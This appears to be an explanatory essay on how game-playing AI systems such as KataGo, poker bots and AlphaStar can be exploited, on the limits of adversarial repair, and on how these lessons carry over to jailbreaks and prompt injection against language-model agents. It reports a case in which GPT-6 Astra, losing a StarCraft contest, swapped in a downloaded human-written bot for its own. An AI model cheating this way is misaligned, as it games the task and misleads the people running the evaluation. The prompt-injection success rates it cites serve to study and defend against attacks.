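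The attack does not depend on computer scoring either. Players in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* had dismissed the passing attack, but a member soon announced a win with a ring under Japanese rules, which people use when they play each other. The bot was a version of KataGo that searched only about 50 positions per move, so it was a much easier opponent than Pelrine's.

These results partly answer the objection that the exploiter had unusual access to its opponent. Pelrine needed only a collection of game records and could not consult KataGo's network during a game. Even the exploiter's access was not unusual, since anyone can download KataGo for free, including its network weights. The researchers gave the exploiter less access than that.

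Still, finding the attack seems to have required that access and a lot of computing. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Go players had come close. A former moderator on the forum recalled a cheat who had tricked a bot into passing too early some years before, and Wu knew that programs misjudged rings, but nobody had realised that an opponent could produce such rings reliably. In this case, about a million games by a program trained to win were a better test than three years of ordinary play by many people.

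### A circle that includes a superhuman program

Tony Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur, played two games against each exploiter. He beat the cyclic exploiter by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing exploiter by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic exploiter also played the public on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

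The exploiter was at some disadvantage in these games because its search assumed that people would move like KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, as the attack does not even carry over well between some versions of KataGo.

The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats Tony Wang, and Tony Wang beats the exploiter. The researchers count a strategy as a genuine exploit only if it shows this kind of non-transitivity. The exploiter's 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so a ranking based on those games would place it more than 1,200 points above the best human player, even though a novice like Wang can beat it.

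At one stage, KataGo's greater strength even seems to have made it easier to exploit. As the exploiter got better at beating the latest version, it began to win less often against a much earlier, weaker one. Pelrine attributes this to the early version's habit of playing many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do. Some of those moves happen to save the group under attack. The stronger version has learned not to waste moves, which is right against almost every opponent.

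Two of the three players in this cycle are weak, so it is consistent with the claim by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles become rare among strong strategies. It shows that a program can be far better than every human in ordinary play and still be almost as exploitable as possible.

### Whether to call such programs superhuman

Wang and colleagues changed "professional-level" in their 2022 title to "superhuman" a year later, when they had an attack that worked against much deeper search. But *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the same games to argue that the best programs are not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat them.

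Some readers replied that Pelrine had not really won by himself, since a computer had found the strategy for him. The explainer compares him to a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in one of his openings and wins with it. That player has still beaten Carlsen. One critic answered that the comparison fails if the player can query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times. Nobody has such a simulation of a human champion, but anyone can have a copy of KataGo. The explainer also expresses doubt that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally poor player could exploit.

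In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who led the project, says that his team now prefers "typically superhuman" to "superhuman". Wu says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's wording is more useful because it separates average performance from worst-case performance. KataGo's results against professionals are as good as ever, but they did not indicate that an amateur could beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

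## Whether repairing known weaknesses makes a bot safe

Fixing a known weakness can make a bot more exploitable. In the three-opening game, a bot that always plays Rush loses a point a game to players who always choose Defend. If the developer switches the bot to Expand, those players lose a point a game instead. But the bot's exploitability rises from 1 to 2, because players who switch to Rush will now win two points a game.

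Repairs to real programs are usually less crude, and some remove a whole class of weaknesses. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early ended every passing attack, but it did nothing against the cyclic attack, in which the exploiter captures a ring of stones. No such simple rule covers rings, so a repair has to come from training, and it may work for the rings in the training games but fail for others.

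In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to protect Go programs from the ring attack. They expected Go to be a favourable case because KataGo is far stronger than any human, its opponents can only make legal moves, and anyone who understands the ring attack can easily teach a novice to stop it. The original exploiter won few or no games against the protected programs. But for each defence, the researchers trained a new exploiter that beat the protected program, with no more access to it than the original exploiter had to KataGo.

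### Three definitions of robustness

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program exactly, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three more practical ways.

A program has human robustness if opponents cannot make it commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can ask a person of ordinary skill to take over for some of the moves. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer picks the moments, so the person doesn't need to know where the program is weak. The word "deliberately" excludes beginners who save a group by luck because they waste moves capturing stones that are already dead. A loss to a much stronger program doesn't count as a failure if a person taking over would lose too.

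A program's training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to produce an opponent that wins a given share of games against it while using no more computing per move. A successful attack shows only that this minimum is no higher than the computing the attack used, since another attack might need less. For a win rate of one half, the minimum can't exceed the computing used to train the program itself, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent.

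Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a Go program's results against an exploiter improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the program's results against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. All the protected programs needed more search to beat the strongest exploiters than to beat that copy, although the copy is far better at ordinary Go than the exploiters are.

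### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

Adversarial training means training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, has started some of its self-play games from positions that the ring attack produces. The share of these games was 0.08 per cent at first and grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other kinds of ring.

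The original exploiter never beat the repaired KataGo, so a test that used only that exploiter would have made the repair look perfect. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the exploiter further against the repaired program, its win rate rose to 92 per cent with only a slight change in strategy. The extra training took 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against the defence in place.

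By December 2023, KataGo had received a year of this training. One adversary, retrained to exploit its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones, still beat it in 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and in 27 per cent when it used 65,536.

To find other kinds of attack, the researchers also further trained an early version of the original exploiter that had not yet learned to use rings. It then won 91 per cent of its games against the December network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider that network superhuman. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the exploiter capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The exploiter then has time to save a group that should have died.

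Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not vary with the superko rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research, Wu suggests that KataGo has overgeneralised. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are fairly common in real games and usually harmless. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

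In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May, the ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift exploiter lost every one of more than 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring exploiter for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). It learned to build larger, more oblong rings, and beat the May network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

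The new exploiter also won 35 per cent of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, while the exploiter trained specifically to beat that network won 27 per cent. The weakness to larger rings therefore probably existed before the February repair, but the earlier exploiter had not found it.

The repairs made the attacks harder for people to carry out. Pelrine, who had beaten an unrepaired KataGo at 100,000 visits, tried all three new attacks by hand against the December network. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the gift attack worked at 1 visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. With the first retrained ring attack, he needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures, so a strong amateur can still carry out at least one of the new attacks.

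### Nine rounds of attack and repair

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between repair and attack, beginning with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original exploiter. In each round, they trained the program until its results against the latest exploiter stopped improving, then froze it and trained the exploiter to beat the new version. The program played 18 per cent of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself. That 18 per cent was a much larger share than Wu had given to ring positions.

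Each repair worked against the exploiter it was meant to stop. At 256 visits, the program soon won more than 95 per cent of these games, but rarely all of them. It also continued to beat the exploiters from earlier rounds, so it did not fall back into old weaknesses, as programs trained by simple self-play can. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped.

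Even so, the ninth version lost 59 per cent of its games to the next exploiter at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The second figure is below half, so it gives no useful lower bound on exploitability. But the program still fails the test of human robustness at that search depth, because the exploiter plays a weak strategy that a person could easily stop by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

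A real attacker would probably not have the eight earlier versions to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more exploiters against the ninth version alone. One started from the early exploiter that had learned nothing about rings, and it still learned a ring attack. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The other won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It also passes for its first few moves, and *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes the reasons as unclear.

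Nine rounds of repair gave the network little protection when it searched briefly but considerably more when it searched deeply. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the first of these exploiters was winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original exploiter had against the unrepaired network. Its progress then slowed, and it levelled off before it could win regularly at 4,096 visits, whereas the original exploiter had moved on quickly to deeper search.

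The repairs may also have made the program worse at ordinary Go. The unrepaired network beat the ninth version in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. In theory, safety does not require this loss, since a perfectly safe strategy would at least break even. Some of the loss may come from the researchers' simplified training, which left out handicap games and several other parts of KataGo's usual method.

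### Replacing the network

Wu attributed the weakness partly to KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information only between neighbouring points. The third defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, in which each layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. It learned entirely by self-play, in 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits it was just short of superhuman, according to *Vision transformer*, and it won two of three games against professionals.

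The original exploiter had never trained against this program but still beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the exploiter won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where the rings are much smaller.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but convolution could still make it worse. The transformer they tested also had far less training than KataGo, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

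*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* provides a more direct comparison. Its two networks were trained on the same million games between strong human players. One had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. Both played 720 games against the original ring exploiter, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of them, and the mixed network lost 24 per cent.

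This is good evidence that the type of network matters, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the exploiter against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair had reduced the same exploiter's win rate to zero, and retraining the exploiter brought it back to 92 per cent. The fall to 24 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well the mixed network would resist an adaptive attack.

### Why the repairs do not generalise

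Tseng and colleagues believe they have ruled out convolution, and they consider self-play the most likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore unusual positions, and may learn a way of judging groups that fails only on rings. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because the two networks that Ju and colleagues compared had learned from human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. Large rings are rare in both self-play and human games, so a shortage of examples is a more plausible cause.

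Programs also misjudge other rare patterns. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones. In one position from the problem, the network rated White's prospects at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data, though it did not test this.

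The networks still failed after their developers had added ring positions, which a shortage of examples does not explain. Wu's explanation is that rings differ in too many ways. A ring may be large or small and may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group involved can have a different number of liberties. Even ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations. An exploiter usually settles on the first variety that works, so nine rounds of training may cover very few varieties.

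Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play produces enough for the network to learn them reasonably well. Little of that knowledge seems to carry over to rings. Pelrine's analysis suggests that people generalise much better, since anyone who knows how to stop one of the nine exploiters would almost certainly know how to stop them all.

### The costs of attack and repair

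Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as repairing the program (282). Wu's repairs probably took little compute too. KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024, and if 0.3 per cent of that went into games that started with a ring, the repairs took about 55 GPU-days. The 8 per cent quoted for the retrained exploiter appears to count all of KataGo's training in this period as defence, which makes attacking seem to need much less compute than repairing.

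The table shows how much training each later exploiter took. The total includes the training of the earlier exploiters it was built on, and the last column compares that total with the training of the program the exploiter was meant to beat.

| Exploiter | Extra training (GPU-days) | Total (GPU-days) | Share of target's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack, December 2023 KataGo | 1,697 | 1,861 | 6% |
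| Retrained ring attack, December 2023 KataGo | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| Larger ring, May 2024 KataGo | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Next exploiter after nine repairs | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Fresh exploiter without rings, ninth version | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Exploiter that passes at first, ninth version | 211 | 2,434 | 9% |
| Retrained ring attack, transformer | 409 | 2,632 | 467% |

The 18-to-1 ratio compares the resources needed to find an attack with those needed to defend against that same attack. It doesn't contradict the premise that finding one winning strategy takes fewer resources than defending against all of them, because a developer who wants to defend against all of them must first find them or wait for someone else to do so. Wu needed few resources to repair KataGo because the researchers had already found the attacks and told him about them. An attacker who kept a new exploit secret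 would not provide that help.

The ratio also depends on choices the researchers made. In the fourth round they started the exploiter against an opponent that was too strong, which they estimate wasted 420 GPU-days. They cut some later rounds short to save computing. As a result, the exploiters from rounds five, six and eight were weak, and the program may have learned less from playing them.

### Finding more attacks or learning more from each

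Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough attacks. An average round took about 568 GPU-days to train the exploiter and 31 to repair the program. A hundred rounds would take about 60,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,511 used for the May 2024 KataGo. If researchers could train exploiters with a tenth of the compute, the total would fall to about 8,800. That would be feasible for a large project, but nobody knows whether a hundred rounds would be enough, especially if each exploiter stops searching once it has found a ring that works.

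A complementary approach is to make the program learn more from each attack. A person who has understood one ring does not need a thousand more examples, and if a program could learn the same way, its developers would not need to find every variety. Tseng and colleagues do not know how to achieve this, and they note that existing training methods for Go programs do not generalise this way. The mixed network of Ju and colleagues may be a step in that direction, since it judged rings better without special training on them.

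The researchers also suggest training methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as PSRO or the method behind DeepNash. In principle, these methods could find ring attacks and train the bot to resist them. But PSRO would need an oracle that can find the attacks, and the original exploiter took more than 2,000 GPU-days to learn its attack well. DeepNash's method does not need an oracle, but strong players still beat the bot it produced fairly often.

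### KataGo's newer networks

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. The update log on its training website lists larger networks in March and April 2026 and, in July, the first official release to support transformers. KataGo began using transformers for self-play at the end of August, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. According to a September entry, training problems are probably still limiting the transformers, so they may soon improve further.

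The log contains no results against trained exploiters. Its Elo ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure strength in ordinary play, not how well a network handles rings. KataGo's transformers may do better than the one Tseng and colleagues tested, which had very little training and no special practice with rings. They come from a much larger project that has included ring positions for years. But an exploiter given 293 GPU-days of extra training beat the May 2024 network, which had received 1.4 years of this practice, so only a new exploiter trained against the current networks would settle the question.

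Repairing the latest network also doesn't fix copies of older ones. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026) still used the May 2024 network to select 200,000 winning and losing positions for its experiments. This is probably harmless, because the positions came from games between players ranked 7 dan or higher, who had no reason to set traps for KataGo. The same network would be riskier for judging positions that an opponent could arrange.

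## Bots that change their strategy or hide it

The argument about fixed bots assumes that a bot's strategy stays the same and that players can observe it. A bot could instead learn from its opponents during play, or its developers could revise it between sessions or try to hide how it plays. All of these make an exploit harder to find or reuse. But a bot that reacts to its opponents also gives them a way to influence it.

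Most commercial bots have neither changed their strategy nor hidden it. Van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck wrote in *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* (2005) that computer opponents did not change after a game's release. Publishers were reluctant to sell opponents that kept learning, because they feared the opponents would learn undesirable behaviour.

### Betting on a habit

Opponent modelling means describing how an opponent plays and using that description to choose moves. It helps in rock-paper-scissors tournaments, where van den Herik and colleagues note that a program playing at random finishes in the middle of the rankings. The strongest programs try to predict their opponents while staying as unpredictable as possible.

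Suppose a bot in the three-opening game normally plays the safe mixture but has come to expect Rush. It now picks Defend outright with probability s and uses the safe mixture the rest of the time. The safe part averages zero against every opening, so only the extra Defends affect the result. The bot gains s points a game if the opponent plays Rush, loses s if the opponent plays Expand, and breaks even against Defend. Its average gain is

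s × (chance of Rush − chance of Expand)

The bet pays whenever Rush is more likely than Expand, but the bot's exploitability has risen from zero to s.

An opponent who plays the safe mixture Rushes five times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Five Rushes in a row are therefore good evidence that the opponent has not been playing the safe mixture, but weaker evidence of what the opponent will do next.

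In poker, the bot also has to guess which cards its opponents held when they folded. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judges that opponent modelling has had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information, and finds that existing methods can fail even against opponents who never change their strategy.

### Feigned habits

An opponent who knows how a bot learns can teach it something false. Suppose the bot starts with s at zero, raises it by 0.1 after every Rush and lowers it by 0.1 after every Expand. The opponent plays Rush ten times, losing nothing on average in the first game and 0.9 points in the tenth, for a total of 4.5. The bot now always plays Defend, so the opponent switches to Expand and wins 1 point, then 0.9, and so on down to 0.1, for a total of 5.5. After twenty games the opponent is a point ahead and s is back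 at zero, so the opponent can repeat the sequence.

The opponent can earn the same 0.05 points a game without a long feint by alternating Rush and Expand, because the bot is always responding to the previous opening. If the bot returns to the safe mixture after a single Expand, the long feint no longer works, but alternating still does.

Smaller steps reduce the loss. With steps of 0.01, the bot loses only 0.005 points a game to these tricks, but it needs a hundred Rushes before it fully exploits someone who always plays Rush. Some learning rules guarantee that the average loss shrinks towards zero over a long series of games, whatever the opponent does. In a short series, the bot still has to choose between learning quickly and being hard to fool.

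An adaptive bot's learning rule is therefore still fixed, and players can study it. If the whole series is treated as one long game, the bot is playing a fixed strategy, and a player who works it out can look for a best response. This is harder than beating a bot that always rushes, but once someone finds a feint that works, others can copy it.

### Restricted Nash responses

A best response to a slightly wrong model of an opponent can do very badly, even when the opponent isn't trying to deceive. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested this in two-player limit hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They watched each of seven poker programs play, usually for five million hands, built a model of it and calculated a best response to the model within a simplified version of the game.

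Each response beat the program it was designed to beat. The most successful won 2.17 small bets per hand from a weak program called A60, almost three times what a player loses by folding every hand. But it lost to all seven other programs in the test, and the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. A program that approximated an equilibrium lost to none of the seven, though it won only 0.093 small bets per hand from A60.

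A small revision to the target weakened the exploit less. Two of the programs used the same method and differed only in how long they had run it. The best response to the first won 75 thousandths a hand from the second, while the response built for the second won 106. An exploit can therefore keep much of its value when a developer improves a bot without changing its basic approach.

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The bot assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy, including the most damaging one. The bot then plays an equilibrium strategy for this modified game. A developer who expects a rival's new release to play three quarters of its hands exactly as the old one did would set p to 0.75.

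The table applies this to the three-opening game, with a model that says the opponent always plays Rush.

| Trust in the model (p) | Bot's chances (Rush, Expand, Defend) | Average if the model is right | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | +3/4 | −1/4 |
| Above 3/4 | Always Defend | +1 | −1 |

The restricted response in the middle row gets three quarters of the available gain with a quarter of the risk. The simpler bot, which adds Defends to the whole safe mixture, would have to risk three quarters of a point for the same gain. The restricted response does better because its extra Defends replace only Expand, the bot's worst opening against Rush. It also makes feints less attractive, because an opponent who pretends to favour Rush loses three quarters of a point in each game spent pretending and wins back only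 a quarter of a point in each game after switching.

Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in poker, where giving up a little of the gain made the bot far less exploitable. They also proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model. The designer still has to choose p by judging how far to trust the model. In the three-opening game, any value high enough to change the bot's play also exposes it to a loss.

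### Exploiting without risking the value of the game

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a stricter goal, which is to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that this is possible in a repeated two-player zero-sum game only if the opponent makes a mistake that loses something even against an equilibrium strategy. They call such a mistake a gift, and the bot can then risk as much as the opponent has given away.

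The three-opening game has no gifts, because every opening averages exactly zero against the safe mixture. An opponent who always plays Rush therefore gives nothing away until the bot takes a risk. The bot can't safely risk points it has already won, because those points came from luck. Suppose the opponent starts with Rush and the bot uses the safe mixture. Half the time, the bot plays Defend and wins a point. If it then risks that point by playing Defend again, a prepared opponent switches to Expand and wins it back. When the bot does not win the first game, it keeps to the safe mixture. Its lucky wins no longer offset its unlucky losses, so on average it is half a point down after two games.

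The four-opening game, which adds Trick, does contain a gift, because its safe strategy beats Defend by half a point on average. Once the opponent has played Defend, the bot can count half a point as earned, whatever the actual result of that game. In the next game it can play Expand or Trick with equal probability. If the opponent plays Defend again, the bot wins a full point instead of half. Otherwise it loses at most half a point on average, so it still at least breaks even over the two games.

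Tracking how much the bot has gained from its opponent's mistakes is harder when cards are hidden. A fold may have been a terrible mistake or the correct play, depending on cards the bot never saw. To be sure its guarantee holds, the bot has to assume the opponent held the cards that make the decision look best, so it will miss some mistakes.

In large games, even the bot's normal strategy is not completely safe. Jeary and Turrini point out that successful no-limit hold'em bots calculate their strategies for a simplified game, and extend safe exploitation to the approximate equilibria this produces. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise treats the usual definition of safety as too strict for these games, and proposes "adaptation safety", which requires only that a bot's attempts to exploit its opponent do not make it more exploitable than it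 already was. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to let a bot adapt, but a bot that meets it can still have all its original weaknesses.

### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker bot to recognise and exploit, on its own, weak play. They started from AlphaHoldem, an existing design that treats each hand separately, and added a transformer that processes all earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of the transformer summarises each completed hand, and another combines the summaries into a description of the session. The rest of the network uses this description along with the cards and bets in the current hand.

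The bot trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions that were likely to have various flaws, and a set of hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. The bot could not do well against all of them with a single style, so it had a reason to use the record.

Murgoci and colleagues tested it on Leduc poker and on Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand against weak opponents. For comparison, it includes the winnings of an equilibrium player and the most that a player who knew each opponent's strategy could win. "Without history" is the same trained bot with its record of earlier hands blanked out.

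| Game and opponents | Bot with history | Bot without history | Equilibrium player | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The record of earlier hands accounts for about half the bot's winnings in Leduc poker and most of them in Kuhn poker. Without that record, the bot did no better than the equilibrium player against new opponents. The equilibrium player's safe strategy can also win much less than a best response. In Kuhn poker, it only broke even against two of the seven training opponents, while a best response would have won a quarter of a big blind per hand from each.

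AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it had not become weaker in other ways. But this test doesn't measure how exploitable the bot is, because an equilibrium player does not try to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. In the three-opening game, for example, an equilibrium player would only break even against a bot that always plays Rush.

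The tests also didn't include an opponent that tried to mislead the bot. Almost all the weak players had fixed strategies. One Kuhn opponent switched between wild betting and constant folding, but it did so every fifty hands regardless of how the bot played. Training an exploiter against AlphaExploitem over whole sessions would be a much better test of whether adaptation protects a bot, because the exploiter could learn to feign a style and then drop it.

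### Libratus and overnight repair

Libratus, a poker bot that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, changed its strategy between sessions without trying to exploit its opponents. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals over twenty days. The professionals could compare notes in the evenings and search together for weaknesses in the bot's play.

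No-limit players can bet almost any amount, but Libratus had calculated its main strategy for only a selection of bet sizes. Early in a hand, it treated any other bet as a similar one from that selection, so the professionals tried unusual amounts to see which ones it handled badly. Each night, part of the program picked out the most important missing bet sizes, based on how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from sizes already in the strategy. It then calculated equilibrium-style replies to those bets and added them to the strategy.

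Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips. With a $100 big blind, that is an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, a margin very unlikely to be due to luck.

This method avoids the danger of feints. The professionals' bets affected which situations Libratus analyzed further, but Libratus did not use them to predict how the professionals would play. If they had made a strange bet only to mislead the bot, it would have spent a night computing a good response to that bet.

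The match does not show how much the overnight repairs contributed, because Libratus also recalculated its strategy during the later stages of each hand and might have won without them. The repairs were feasible partly because the developers already had a reliable way to calculate a reply to a missing bet size, whereas KataGo's developers had no such method for rings.

Changing a bot regularly helps much less if each version is weak. Suppose a bot for the three-opening game plays Rush for one week, Expand for the next and Defend for the following two. Over the month, its openings match the safe mixture exactly. But if players play 1,000 games a week against it and need 50 to notice the current opening and spread the word, the bot loses about 1.2 points a game on average. It would lose nothing on average if it drew its opening at random from that mixture before every game. Regular revisions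 protect a bot only to the extent that they come faster than players can discover its weaknesses and share them.

### Language models that rewrite StarCraft bots

Revising a whole bot used to take a programmer days or weeks, but language models can now do it within an hour. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a contest in which each model has an hour to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War. The model can compile its code, play practice games against bots of various strengths, read reports of those games and try again. Its code at the end of the hour is its final bot.

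*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports results for nine models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, but its bots won only 7 per cent of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, three of the strongest human-written bots. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, with one of the better scores despite practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

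In a separate live contest at the start of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's bot had been losing to human-written bots, including one called Pluto. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that the model then downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and used it in place of its own. McPheeters, who runs the contest, restored the model's earlier code and let it continue. *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that it then beat all the other high-level bots except Pluto.

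Nielsen had tried to prevent a similar kind of copying. The licence published with *Stardust* forbids people from entering modified versions in StarCraft AI competitions without written permission, because many barely altered copies of an earlier bot, Locutus, had been entered in tournaments in 2018. Copying a strong bot improves average results at once, but the copy also has the original's weaknesses.

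The later wins are evidence that a program can beat fixed opponents by revising its code, but weaker evidence that revision makes a bot safe from exploitation. GPT-6 Astra had an advantage because it could change its code after seeing how the human-written bots played, while those bots stayed the same. The reports do not give the number of games behind the wins, and nobody then trained an exploiter against the revised bot. A model that keeps whatever works against the current opponent may also overfit to it.

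The swap also gives some support to the publishers' old fear about bots that keep changing after release. The developer of a fixed bot at least knows which program is playing. If a model rewrites the bot between games, someone has to check each version for unwanted changes as well as for strength. The one-hour benchmark now switches off web search and gives the models no other internet access, so they could not repeat this trick there.

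### AlphaStar's anonymous games

In 2019 DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity from its human opponents, though the bot did not adapt to them. Blizzard, StarCraft's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the public European ladder against people who had agreed to take part. DeepMind wanted ordinary games, and people who recognise a bot play differently. Some try strange tactics to confuse it, and others copy tactics that worked for earlier opponents. The final version was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

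DeepMind had already seen a player exploit a recognisable weakness in AlphaStar. In December 2018, an earlier version beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by five games to none. DeepMind used a different program from its league in each game, so a habit that MaNa noticed in one could be missing from the next. In January 2019, he beat a new version in a live exhibition game.

During that game, MaNa flew a transport carrying a few strong units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its army back to defend, and MaNa pulled the transport away. He repeated this several times, and AlphaStar kept marching its army home instead of attacking or leaving a few suitable defenders behind. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army, which won the game.

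This was only one game, and the new version may simply have been weaker than those MaNa had faced before. It had trained for only a week, and it had to move a camera around the map, whereas the earlier versions could see every visible area at once. Still, the game shows that an opponent can discover a weakness and use it repeatedly within a single game. Hiding the bot's identity or changing the program before the next game would not have prevented that.

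As with DeepNash's online games, anonymity made the ladder a better test of average-case performance but a worse test of worst-case performance. A bot on sale can't be anonymous, because its customers know what they are playing. Its developer can still keep the strategy secret, but every game reveals a little of it. After ten games against the bot that chooses each of the three openings equally often, one player can estimate the chance of each opening only to within about thirty percentage points. If 2,000 such players pool their 20,000 games, they can estimate it to within less than one percentage point.

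Players take longer to reconstruct more complicated strategies. Ataraxos's secret starting arrangements would probably stay secret for far more games than the probabilities a bot uses to choose among three openings. But players rarely need to know the complete strategy to beat a bot. MaNa, for example, only needed to notice how AlphaStar responded to one transport.

A bot that plays the safe mixture also has to keep its next opening secret, but only for one game. A bot that depends on hiding its whole strategy loses more protection with every game it plays.

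## What carries over to deployed AI systems

Companies that offer language models to the public face much the same problem as developers of a fixed bot, since anyone can try to beat the model and publish what works. The comparison fits best for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Some attackers are users who try to get help that the company has forbidden, which is called jailbreaking. Others use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it, such as on a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

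In game terms, the agent's strategy is the whole system: the model, the company's instructions, any filters around the model, and the tools it may use. The attacker's strategy is the text they choose.

### A fixed model and many attempts

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same until the next release. The model picks its words partly at random, but an attack yesterday doesn't change the probabilities today. An agent with no record of earlier tasks resembles the StarCraft bot that cannot learn from its last forty losses. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark in which an attacking model sees the agent's earlier replies and changes its approach between rounds, while the agent treats every round as new. Attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time when only the attacker's first turn counted, but that figure excludes everything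 an attacker could learn by continuing.

Attackers can usually keep trying after an attempt fails. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a single prompt injection against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

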